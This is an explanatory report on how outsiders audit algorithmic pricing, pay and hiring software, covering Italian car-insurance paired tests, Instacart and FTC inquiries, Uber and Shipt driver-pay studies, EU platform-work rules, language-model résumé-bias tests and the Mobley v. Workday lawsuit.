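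### Changing the customer: car insurance in Italy

Showing that a personal characteristic affects a price requires a paired test. AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace* describes a simple one from 2002. Udo Enwereuzor, who has Italian and Nigerian nationality, phoned a car insurer twice, gave a different nationality each time, and got two different prices.

COSPE, the non-profit where Enwereuzor worked, later did the same thing more systematically. It requested quotes using the real details of two Italian researchers, then changed the details about origin and asked again. In a lawsuit in Milan, campaigners accused the insurer Quixa of raising a €414 quote to €625 when the driver came from Cameroon, according to the anti-racism website Cronache di ordinario razzismo.

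Italy's anti-discrimination office recommended in 2012 that insurers charge Italians and foreigners the same, all else being equal. In November 2014 the insurance regulator, IVASS, wrote to insurers that surcharges based on country of birth were highly discriminatory, as reported in Cronache di ordinario razzismo's *Ivass stop tariffe rc auto discriminatorie*. IVASS asked them to stop considering country of birth, but the letter was not binding. The law was firmer on sex, because the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2011 that insurers may not use it to set premiums.

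In *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, Fabris, Mishler and colleagues (2021) tested whether insurers were complying by inventing 2,160 drivers and requesting quotes for them on a popular comparison website in July 2020. They combined two sexes, six birthplaces, three ages, three cities of residence, two cars, two yearly mileages and six accident records, leaving out 18-year-olds with powerful cars because the law forbids them from driving such cars. The site returned 19,608 quotes from nine companies.

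They requested quotes in blocks of 12, one for each combination of sex and birthplace, with everything else identical. They shuffled the order within each block so that a price change during the session was equally likely to affect any of the 12. They also repeated the first request at the end of a block to measure how much quotes changed for the same driver, though by mistake they did this for only 71 of the 180 blocks. The published method of the Instacart test includes no such check.

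| Comparison | Median difference, cheapest quote | Median difference, average of five cheapest | Within €5, average of five cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Rome instead of Milan | €10 | €7 | 5% |
| Born in Naples instead of Milan | €27 | €53 | 6% |
| Born in Romania instead of Milan | €17 | €39 | 9% |
| Born in Ghana instead of Milan | €57 | €84 | 5% |
| Born in Laos instead of Milan | €56 | €78 | 6% |
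| Woman instead of man | €0 | €0 | 39% |
| Same driver twice | €0 | €0 | 89% |

All the birthplace differences were statistically significant, and the median differences disadvantaged drivers born outside Milan. In extreme cases, the driver born in Laos paid €1,000 more. Only 69 citizens of Laos lived in Italy, so insurers could hardly have learned from claims data that people born there drive badly. Fabris and colleagues conclude that the surcharge plausibly reflects somebody's choice, perhaps inadvertent, rather than a statistical finding.

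Sex affected quotes, sometimes in favour of women and sometimes of men. The average of the five cheapest quotes differed by more than €5 in 61% of the pairs of a woman and a man, compared with 11% of the pairs of identical requests. The median difference was zero, so neither sex did worse overall, and an audit that reported only averages would have missed the effect.

The gaps were partly due to which insurers appeared in the results. Among the pairs with the largest gaps in favour of the man, the company that gave him the cheapest quote was missing from the woman's results 84% of the time. Young drivers also had fewer insurers to choose from, with the 18-year-olds seeing 7.1 quotes on average and the 32-year-olds 9.8.

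The comparison site could have caused the birthplace differences, so Fabris and colleagues requested another 288 quotes directly from one insurer and found that birthplace and sex had the same influence there. Four of the nine companies didn't seem to use either factor, which makes it hard for the others to argue that they need to.

Testers can control invented driver profiles much more than they can control volunteers, but invented profiles can't show how many real customers are affected. The car insurance audit gave drivers born in Laos as much weight as drivers born in Milan, although very few real drivers were born in Laos. It also depended on a form that asks for sex and birthplace and gives anyone a quote. Instacart has no field for changing a shopper's race or past purchases, so testers would need fake accounts with different shopping histories.

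### What Italian insurers and their regulator did next

Fabris and colleagues didn't name the insurers. A journalist for AlgorithmWatch repeated the method and identified four that varied prices by birthplace: Genertel, Mps, Con.Te and Quixa, the company from the Milan lawsuit.

Genertel denied using birthplace and said that invented data can produce unreliable prices. The researchers replied that this would mean an insurer gives invalid quotes to any driver who isn't in its databases. The drivers born in Milan were also invented, so invented data doesn't seem to explain why only the others' prices were higher. Mps said that people who live away from their birthplace drive less and have fewer accidents. That might explain some differences between Italian cities, but it would make drivers born in Ghana cheaper to insure, and the audit found the opposite.

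IVASS had asked insurers to stop years before the audit, and the audit doesn't seem to have changed much. In 2022 the regulator surveyed 93 insurers about machine learning. Of the companies using it in ways that affect customers, 56% said they had internal checks for fairness (Vergati, Rositano and Laurenza, 2023, *Indagine sull'utilizzo degli algoritmi di Machine Learning da parte dalle imprese assicurative*). The report doesn't mention the audit or birthplace. An insurer can also charge foreigners more without machine learning, by adding a line to an ordinary price table.

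In January 2024 a second team repeated the audit with 7,680 requests. Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Testing software for non-discrimination*, found that the cheapest quote was a median of €125 higher for drivers born in Morocco than for otherwise identical drivers born in Milan, and €103 higher for drivers born in China. These differences are larger than in 2020, but the two audits used different countries and driver profiles, so they don't show that the problem got worse. The median difference between women and men was again zero. The comparison site had started blocking automated requests, so the team had to enter some by hand and test fewer values.

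### Instacart ends its price tests

Before publication, Instacart first said that only 10 retailers took part in the experiments and that retailers control their own prices. Target then told the researchers that it had no business relationship with Instacart and didn't set the prices shown there. Instacart acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added a charge for its own costs. It had been testing how large to make this charge, and said those tests were over.

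The findings came out on 9 December 2025. On 22 December Instacart announced that it was ending all price experiments by retailers on its platform, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Instacart had described those tests as random. It still lets retailers and food brands test promotions and discounts, and it says brands may use behavioural data for these. Customers can still pay different prices, because some get a discount and others don't.

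Since November 2025, New York has required companies to tell customers clearly when they use personal data to set a price. On 8 January 2026 the state's attorney general wrote to Instacart that its disclosures were hard to find and asked for its agreements with 14 retailers and brands, but did not accuse it of a proven violation. The law probably doesn't apply to a purely random experiment, so whether prices are personalised or merely vary also matters legally.

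Before the test, lawmakers in Colorado and California had proposed limits on personalised pricing. The Colorado sponsors dropped their bill after industry opposition, and the California sponsor narrowed a bill to grocery stores and then postponed it. After the findings came out, a Pennsylvania state senator cited them when announcing a bill, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a federal ban on using personal data to set individual prices. By August 2026, states had enacted new statutes on personalised pricing, according to *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* by the law firm InfoLawGroup.

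### The Federal Trade Commission's study

On 17 December 2025 Reuters reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, had opened an investigation into Instacart's pricing software in response to the test. The FTC wouldn't confirm this, but told Consumer Reports that it was "disturbed" by what it had read. The next day Instacart agreed to refund $60 million to customers in an unrelated FTC case about delivery charges and subscriptions.

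In August 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on personalised pricing. Under the policy, the FTC would treat the use of personal data to set individual prices as potentially deceptive or unfair unless the company clearly discloses that it does this, on what basis and with which data (*FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing*, 2026). In the proposal, the FTC concedes that Congress has not given it the power to ban the practice in all circumstances.

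On 28 October the FTC (2026) ordered nine companies to explain how they set prices: Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. The ride-hailing and delivery companies must also explain how they set individual workers' pay.

These orders are part of a study, not an enforcement action. The FTC issued them under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it collect information without a specific law enforcement purpose. It hasn't accused any of the nine companies of breaking the law, and the study by itself can't lead to a fine. But the companies must answer, and the FTC can ask a federal court to force them to comply.

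The new FTC study follows one from 2024, when the agency used the same power to question eight firms that advertised tools for setting individual prices. A new chair, Andrew Ferguson, later closed that earlier study. *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the FTC now says it learned nothing from these middlemen about actual pricing decisions and is presenting the new study as a correction. James mentions the Instacart test only as background, and neither article says the test led to the new study.

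The companies must reply within 45 days of receiving the orders, so the first answers are due in mid-December 2026. The replies must describe the inputs, tools and procedures behind the companies' prices, which outsiders couldn't learn from screenshots however many shoppers they recruited. The FTC hasn't said when it will publish its findings.

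## Uber drivers' pay: pooled records and data-access requests

A British Uber driver sees what a trip pays but not what the passenger paid for it, and so can't work out how much Uber kept. Drivers can get round this by using data-protection law, which lets people demand a copy of the records a company holds about them. For a study published in 2025, researchers at Oxford pooled the records of 258 drivers who had done so. Most of the drivers they could follow earned less per hour after Uber changed its pay system in 2023, and Uber's share of the fare began to vary widely from trip to trip.

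### What one driver can't see

Uber originally set British fares by time and distance and kept a fixed percentage, first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced what it calls dynamic pricing in London, and it seems to have extended this to the whole UK by the summer. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary separately, depending on the place, the time, the likelihood of a cancellation and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose. Uber also removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly earnings reports. Some drivers began asking passengers what they had paid, and one learned that a trip that earned him or her £32 had cost the passenger £64. Uber has since banned drivers from asking passengers about their fares.

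Hourly earnings don't reveal much to one driver either, because they go up and down anyway. If hourly pay typically varies by s from week to week, then a comparison of two periods has a typical error of

s × √(2/n)

where n is the number of weekly records in each period. Suppose pay varies by £4 and Uber cuts it by £1. For one driver who compares four weeks before with four weeks after, the typical error is £2.83, which easily hides the cut. For 100 drivers over the same weeks it is 28p. But pooling only averages out the luck of individual drivers. A drop in demand or an influx of new drivers affects everyone at once, and it looks the same in a pool of 100 drivers as in a pool of 10,000.

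### Getting the records out of Uber

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept in its own law after Brexit, gives people the right to make these data-access requests. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit, makes them on behalf of gig workers. Its founder, James Farrar, is a former Uber driver who won a 2021 UK Supreme Court ruling that Uber's drivers are workers with rights such as the minimum wage.

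Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, worked with the organisation for two years and asked a group of 15 drivers what they wanted to know. The 258 drivers' records covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver, without any number linking a payment to a trip, so the researchers matched the two by their timestamps. They then calculated

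Uber's share = 1 − (driver's pay ÷ passenger's fare)

Pooling records from data-access requests is a form of data donation and has the usual limits, but the company must supply the records, including some that ordinary users never see. The researchers warn that getting a proper reply often requires complaints to regulators and help from lawyers.

Binns and colleagues calculated hourly pay by dividing each driver's weekly payments, minus Uber's charges, by the hours worked. Uber counts only time spent on a trip or on the way to a pickup as work. The employment tribunal in Farrar's case also counted time spent waiting in the app for a job. The figures below are adjusted for inflation but do not subtract fuel, insurance or other costs. The last row can be calculated from the other two.

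| Measure | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Share of working time not spent waiting | 60% | 53% | −7 points |

The researchers could follow 114 drivers through both years. Average hourly pay fell for 93 of them and rose for 21.

Uber's average share of the fare remained 25%, but its median share was 29%. It kept more than half of some fares, while on other trips it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. The 25% average counts every trip equally, whatever the fare. If Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share is 25%, but it keeps 34% of the money (£17 of £50). Binns and colleagues found that Uber tended to keep a larger share of higher fares, so it probably kept more than 25% of the money overall.

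They also calculated that what Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose by 38%, from £8.47 in 2020–22 to £11.70 in 2023–24. They don't describe either figure as adjusted for inflation. If neither is, inflation explains most of the increase, because UK retail prices rose by about a quarter between the two periods.

Another of their conclusions, that drivers earn less per minute on trips with higher fares, is doubtful. They grouped trips by Uber's share of the fare, which would produce this pattern even if pay were unrelated to the fare. Suppose four equally long trips cover every combination of a £20 or £30 fare and £12 or £18 in pay. Uber's share is highest on the trip with the £30 fare and £12 in pay, and lowest on the one with the £20 fare and £18 in pay. Yet average pay is £15 at either fare.

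### Other explanations

Most of the fall in hourly pay came from drivers spending more of their time waiting. If they had still spent 60% of their time on jobs, hourly pay, counting waiting time, would have fallen by about 66p instead of £3.14. Waiting depends on how many passengers and drivers there are, and drivers told the researchers that Uber had recently taken on thousands more drivers. Uber doesn't pay for waiting, so extra drivers cost it little. Uber may therefore be largely responsible for the fall in pay even if its pricing software isn't. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay or waiting.

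However, lower demand can't explain the change in Uber's share. Under the old rule, Uber took the same percentage of every fare, regardless of demand. The spread in its share, from below zero to above 50%, must come from the new rule and is the study's strongest finding.

Selection bias is a bigger problem for the pay figures. The drivers were volunteers from among about 100,000 in the UK, and Uber began sending the records used in the study in October 2023, months after the change. A driver whose pay had just dropped had more reason to sign up, and comparing the same drivers before and after doesn't correct for that. The bias probably matters less for the figures on Uber's share, because drivers couldn't see that share when they volunteered.

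The records also lack passenger fares from February 2022 to February 2023, when the field that had contained them contained something else, so the researchers couldn't calculate Uber's share for the year before dynamic pricing. According to Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, a page recruiting drivers for a lawsuit, Uber made its commission variable in 2022. If that is right, the change began during the period with missing fares, so the "before" year in the pay comparison already includes part of it.

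A similar recording change may have affected the researchers' test of whether pay had become less predictable. They trained a statistical model on one year's trips, used it to predict pay in a later year, and scored it with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors ÷ sum of squared differences from average pay)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and a negative score is worse than guessing the average every time. A model trained on 2021 data scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 data scored −54 for 2023. Binns and colleagues conclude that dynamic pricing had made drivers' experience much less useful. But they also found that a model trained on 2017 data scored 0.79 for 2023, and one trained on 2019 data scored 0.83 for 2024. Old patterns shouldn't work that well if dynamic pricing had made them useless. It seems at least as likely that something was odd about the 2022 data.

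Uber said that it did "not recognise the figures" and that its percentage, averaged over a week, had been stable for several years, according to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*. That is compatible with both the 25% average in the study and the variation between trips. Uber has shown drivers a weekly average since about the end of 2024, but it still doesn't show them a figure for each trip. It also said that UK drivers took home more than £1 billion in the first quarter of 2025, up from a year earlier (TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025)). Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls, if more drivers work or they work longer. Uber has the records to calculate hourly pay for every driver in the country, but its statement didn't include an hourly figure.

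### Screenshots from Shipt workers

Workers can also collect pay records without asking the company. Shipt, an American grocery-delivery company owned by Target, used to pay $5 per order plus 7.5% of the order's value. In 2020 it switched to an undisclosed formula that it called fairer. Calacci and Pentland (2022), in *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, describe a tool they built with workers who suspected a pay cut. Workers texted screenshots of their pay history, and software read the amounts and calculated what the old formula would have paid. For example, one order worth $187.55 paid $14.00, while the old formula would have paid $19.07.

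The final data covered 5,271 orders from 140 workers. Orders under the new formula paid more on average ($13.58, compared with $12.36), but 41% of the workers were earning less than they would have under the old formula. Noor reports in *Shipt's 'Effort-Based' Model Is Cutting Pay for 40% of Workers, Study Shows* that these workers earned an average of 11% less per trip.

This comparison is better than the one for Uber's hourly pay because it applies two formulas to the same order, so a quiet month or a run of small orders can't produce a difference. Misread screenshots still can, because the software sometimes dropped a digit and turned $16 into $6. Calacci and Pentland therefore kept only orders where the pay and tip added up to the recorded total. Organisers recruited the volunteer workers online, so the 41% may not hold for Shipt's whole workforce. The method also works only if outsiders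 know the old formula.

Workers went on strike over the new system in October 2020 and demanded transparent pay. No legislature appears to have used the results.

### FairFare and the Colorado law

FairFare, a tool from the Workers' Algorithm Observatory at Princeton, reached lawmakers. Its designers first planned to have passengers scan a code in the car and enter what they had paid. Drivers pointed out that a passenger might complain and Uber might then close the driver's account. Drivers now link their Uber account to Argyle, a payroll-data service, which retrieves both the fare and the driver's pay. Two of the researchers, one of whom drives for Uber, booked rides with each other and confirmed that the amounts were right. Drivers don't have to make a formal data request, but the tool still relies on Uber's records. It couldn't cover Lyft because the data from Lyft accounts didn't include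 fares.

*FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) covers 76,625 rides by 45 drivers recruited by a Colorado union. Uber's share averaged 30%, though the true average is lower because the researchers left out rides on which Uber lost money. The share peaked at about 44% around 2021–22 and had fallen to about 24% by early 2024. Drivers who answered a survey had guessed that Uber took 55%, but the actual figure for them was 33%. They thought 21% would be fair.

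A Colorado bill on transparency for drivers failed in 2023, and some organisers blamed this on the companies' lobbyists having data when the organisers had none. The next bill, SB 24-75, became law in June 2024. Since February 2025, it has required ride-hailing companies to show drivers, after each trip, what the passenger paid and what the driver received. It doesn't limit Uber's share or set minimum pay. The organisers said FairFare had helped them negotiate and draft the bill, though Calacci and colleagues couldn't trace any particular wording to FairFare. The organisers found extreme cases, such as rides where Uber took 80% or more, more useful than the average.

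### The Amsterdam rulings

The right to a copy of one's data doesn't necessarily include an explanation of how a company uses it. In July 2020 four British drivers sued Uber for both the data and the explanation in Amsterdam, where the company has its European headquarters. Their union alleged that Uber kept secret profiles with tags for lateness, cancellations and attitude (DutchNews.nl (2020)). Other drivers brought cases against Uber over dismissals by software, and against Ola, another ride-hailing company.

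In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in the drivers' favour. It ordered Uber and Ola to hand over more data and to explain automated decisions that significantly affected drivers, including Uber's decisions on pay and Ola's use of fraud scores and earnings profiles. The court held that trade secrets were no reason to withhold information needed to explain such decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

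In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for not fully complying with a court order in a case about two drivers dismissed by software, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply. The files Uber sent drivers in the Oxford study contained their trips and payments but didn't show how Uber sets pay. Ola left the UK in 2024, and its data doesn't seem to have led to a published pay audit.

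In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over automated account suspensions and closures, not pay. Uber said it would appeal. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, CNIL.

### A claim for lost pay

In November 2025, Worker Info Exchange's sister foundation, WIE International, formally warned Uber of legal action over pay (ETUC's *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025)). In 2026 it filed a collective claim in Amsterdam on behalf of about 241,000 drivers in the UK and six EU countries. The foundation argues that Uber's software sets pay and allocates trips through fully automated decisions with significant effects, which the GDPR restricts. It also challenges Uber's use of drivers' data to train its software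 and past transfers of their data to the United States.

WIE International hired the economics consultancy Oxera to estimate drivers' losses from records obtained through data-access requests. According to WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the writ, 66.7% of the UK drivers in the data lost income, by an average of £5,337 a year. In the Dutch data, 48% lost an average of €7,508. These averages cover only the drivers who lost income. If the other drivers had broken even, the average loss across all drivers in the data would be about £3,560 in the UK and €3,600 in the Netherlands. Any gains among them would lower these averages.

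The loss estimates are preliminary, and to win compensation the foundation will have to show that the automated decisions caused the losses. Uber will probably raise the same objections about demand, waiting and volunteers that apply to the Oxford study. An outside investor is paying for the lawsuit and could receive up to 25% of drivers' compensation.

Drivers also allege that Uber has offered the same job to different people at different rates. Uber replied that it doesn't adjust offers to an individual driver's behaviour or use a driver's history of accepting trips to personalise pay, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over 'soulless' and 'scary' AI algorithm*. Records of completed trips can't show whether this happens, because each trip has only one driver. As with Instacart, testers would need to compare what several people were offered at the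 same moment, in this case for the same job.

### The Platform Work Directive

A new EU law, the Platform Work Directive, should spare some workers from having to gather this information themselves. It requires companies such as Uber to tell workers, their representatives and public authorities how automated systems monitor workers and make decisions about them. Workers can ask for an explanation of an automated decision, and humans must take or review the most serious decisions. Companies must also regularly give the authorities data on how many people work through them and on what terms. But the Directive doesn't ban dynamic pay or require Uber to publish its share of each fare.

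The EU Platform Work Directive also creates a presumption that platform workers are employees if the facts indicate that the company controls and directs them, and the company then has to prove otherwise. That may not help every driver. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber drivers were independent contractors (Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri, 2026, *The EU Platform Work Directive*). The directive's main rules on automated systems also cover the self-employed, so drivers could still use them. British drivers can't, because the UK has left the EU.

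EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and it isn't yet clear how many did. Progress was slow in August, and the main provisions of the Czech draft were due to take effect a month after the deadline (Szabová, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, 2026). Germany was still drafting its law in May (DLA Piper, *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)*, 2026). In a country that has missed the deadline, drivers generally can't enforce the Directive against a private company, and data-access requests remain their main way to get pay records.

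## Hiring software: invented applicants and the Workday lawsuit

Unlike an Uber driver, who can demand a record of every trip, a job applicant usually gets a two-line rejection or silence, and can't tell whether software scored the application or whether anybody read it. Researchers investigate by inventing applicants and seeing how employers, or the software itself, treat them. Derek Mobley, an American with little evidence beyond more than 100 rejections, sued the software company Workday in 2023, and more than 15,000 people have since joined the case. The two sides still dispute whether Workday's software scored most of those people.

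### Invented applicants at real companies

Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment measured discrimination among employers in general. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent enough applications to compare individual companies. They submitted more than 83,000 invented applications to 108 of the largest US employers and assigned the names at random. Employers responded to Black-sounding names 2.1 percentage points less often than to white-sounding ones. The gap varied a great deal between companies, and the fifth with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the lost responses. Men and women received responses at about the same rate on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

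This kind of test covers everything from the upload form to the recruiter's phone call. The employer is responsible for all of it, so a regulator investigating an employer may not need to know whether a program or a person caused a gap in response rates. Anyone who wants to hold the software's maker responsible does need to know, and can't find out from response rates alone.

### One person, two personalities

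In *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction in Hiring*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) tested Humantic AI and Crystal, two commercial products that claimed to predict a job seeker's personality from a résumé or an online profile. They were checking for consistency rather than discrimination, so they kept the person the same, changed something irrelevant to personality, and looked at whether the scores changed.

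The scores varied a lot. Crystal often gave different results for the same résumé depending on whether it arrived as a PDF or as plain text. Humantic AI scored a person's résumé differently from the same person's LinkedIn profile, and it also linked documents to other information about people, often wrongly. These differences didn't reflect changes in personality, so Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither product was a valid test. Their method is useful to outsiders because it doesn't require knowing what the right score would be. It can't show that a product works, though, because a program that gave everyone the same score would pass. The results also describe the two products only as they were four years ago.

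### Language models as recruiters

More recent tests give résumés to general-purpose language models. An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five models score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with the applicants' race and sex assigned at random. Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and asked which candidate was better. Rozado presented each pair twice, swapping the names the second time.

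Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to invite a candidate to an interview. They added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10%. In an earlier test, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan used models that turn each text into a list of numbers, then ranked more than 500 résumés by how close their numbers were to a job description's.

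| Test | Result by sex | Result by race |
|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Women scored higher | Black men scored lower |
| Rozado | Models chose women 56.9% of the time | Not tested |
| Karvonen and Marks | Women favoured | Black candidates favoured over white ones |
| Wilson and Caliskan | Women's names favoured in 11.1% of comparisons | White-sounding names favoured in 85.1% of comparisons |

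The percentages in the table measure different things. Wilson and Caliskan's 85.1% is the share of their comparisons in which white-sounding names had a statistically significant advantage, and it doesn't show how large the advantage was. An and colleagues estimated that the biases they found would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks found gaps in interview rates of up to 12 points.

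Rozado's figure takes a little unpacking. A model that ignored the names would pick the same CV both times, and so choose each sex half the time. If f is the share of pairs in which the model picked the woman both times, and m the share in which it picked the man both times, then

women's share of choices = ½ + ½ × (f − m)

A share of 56.9% therefore means that f exceeded m by about 14 percentage points. But when the models rated CVs one at a time, the women's advantage was negligible. A forced choice between similar candidates magnifies a slight preference, much as Twitter's crop magnified slight differences in scores. Shortlisting the top ten of 500 applications probably has some of the same effect.

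The results differ most for Black men, who did worse than comparable white men in two tests and better in Karvonen and Marks'. The tests used different models, tasks and wording, so it is hard to say which difference was responsible. But when Karvonen and Marks varied the wording, their models showed little bias with a bare prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, and gaps appeared once the realistic details were added. Their models could also infer race from the college on a résumé, so deleting the name isn't a complete remedy. All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how newer models would behave.

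### Why a test of a model isn't a test of a product

The vendor of a hiring product decides what goes into it. The vendor may use a language model or something much simpler, may hide applicants' names, and may turn scores into categories before a recruiter sees them. Employers then choose their own settings. If the company's name in a prompt can change who gets an interview, these choices could easily matter more than which model the product uses.

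According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Workday's Candidate Skills Match, for example, extracts skills from the employer's job posting and the application, then shows the employer how well they match, with labels such as "strong", "good", "fair" and "low". If a tool like this never uses names, changing the applicant's name will have no effect. The tool could still put older people at a disadvantage, for example by failing to recognise an older term for the same skill. A paired test would detect that only if the tester thought to vary the term.

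Outsiders can't feed résumés into an employer's copy of the software and read off the labels. They could send invented applicants to two sets of employers, one with the feature switched on and one with it off, and calculate

effect of the software = (younger rate − older rate, with the feature on) − (younger rate − older rate, with it off)

where each rate is the share of applicants who get a response. If about 10% of applicants get one, a tester would need roughly 7,000 applications in each of the four groups, or 28,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2 percentage points. That is expensive but smaller than Kline, Rose and Walters' experiment. The harder part is finding out which employers have the feature switched on, because most don't announce it. Employers that switch it on may also differ in other ways, such as how many applications they receive.

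### What Mobley could see

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a disability. By his account, he has applied since 2017 for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday to screen applicants, and every company turned him down. He could tell that the companies shared a vendor because employers send applicants to Workday's platform to fill in the form. Some rejections came within hours, and one arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

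Four more applicants over 40 joined him in 2025. The group had submitted more than 3,000 applications through Workday, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicant Seeks to Expand AI Workplace Screener Lawsuit*. Some of their rejections came within minutes (IBTimes UK's *Workday Hit With Lawsuit*).

Mobley's 100 straight rejections could have happened without discrimination. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs later cited testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had had that chance, independently of the others, the chance of 100 straight rejections would have been about 1 in 2,700. But the average presumably includes many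 jobs that are easy to get. With a 2% chance per application, 13% of people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. Mobley's applications also weren't independent, because the same person with much the same work history submitted them all.

The speed of the rejections suggests automation, but an employer can automate rejections without AI, for example by turning away everyone who answers "no" to a question about work permits. Rejections of one person by a hundred different employers with the same vendor suggest a common cause, which could be Workday's software or Mobley's résumé. Mobley also couldn't see from outside how older applicants fared compared with younger ones, or Black applicants compared with white ones.

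### Why the case went ahead

It was still enough to get past Workday's motion to dismiss. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin found it plausible that employers had delegated part of the job of rejecting applicants to Workday's tools, and that the tools had created a discriminatory disparity. Workday's own marketing helped the case, because its website offered to cut hiring time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward", which suggests that the software did more than file applications.

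Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, but accepted that it could be its customers' agent, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). She also threw out the claim that Workday meant to discriminate. The claim that survived was disparate impact. To win on it, Mobley has to show a significant disparity, identify the practice at issue, and prove that the practice caused the disparity. (The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported him at this stage. It cited its own guidance on AI and adverse impact, which it later deleted, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes.)

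On 16 May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action on the age claim. Each person has to opt in to a collective action, whereas a class action normally includes everyone who fits the definition. Preliminary approval therefore mainly allows the plaintiffs to notify people who might want to join. The standard at this stage is low. Lin described it as close to plausibility, with a stricter review to come once the parties had exchanged evidence.

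Workday wanted a higher standard because some discovery had already taken place. Lin refused, partly because a company could then hold back important documents until after the early ruling. She also refused to limit the collective to people who were qualified for every job and had never had an interview. Mobley's side had argued in *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Providing Notice of Collective Action* that qualifications don't matter to a disparate impact claim, and Lin agreed. She reasoned that the injury is having to compete on unequal terms, so an applicant who would have lost anyway can still ask the court to stop the unequal treatment. This makes standing easier to establish for applicants than for people who never saw an advertisement. Getting money is harder and may well depend on qualifications.

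The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Under Lin's definition of that phrase, Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application and produced a result short of a recommendation to hire. That result must also have either reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection. The collective excludes applicants rejected purely by the employer's own criteria, even if Workday's software applied those criteria. Lin compared that situation to an employer sorting a spreadsheet by age, for which nobody would sue the spreadsheet's maker.

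The definition is sensible, but hardly any applicant can tell whether they meet it, because the rejection email looks the same either way. Lin left the parties to work out questions such as whether a "good" match counted as a recommendation.

Workday warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software over the period, so the notice might invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to withhold notice. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to opt in, according to *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs.

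### The missing records

In her May 2025 order, Lin was fairly optimistic about the evidence. Workday could see which customers had switched on its AI features. It also hosted the applicants' data, and its contracts with customers allowed access under a court order. She thought graduation years could often be used to estimate applicants' ages.

The lawsuit has moved slowly. In July 2025, Judge Lin ordered Workday to list the customers that used features from HiredScore, which Workday had bought in 2024 (Livermore Vine, *Judge orders Workday to provide list of clients using AI features* (2025)). In January 2026, a week before their request for a class action was due, the plaintiffs asked for six more months. They complained that Workday had produced documents late or incompletely, according to the court's order (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Mobley v. Workday,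 Inc* (2026)).

On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. In US discovery, a party only has to produce what it possesses or controls. Workday's standard contract gives each customer ownership of its own data (CDF Labor Law, 2026), and Beeler held that the contract's exception for court orders didn't give Workday control of it. The plaintiffs had also subpoenaed some of the employers. Some of those told them to ask Workday, and Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate.

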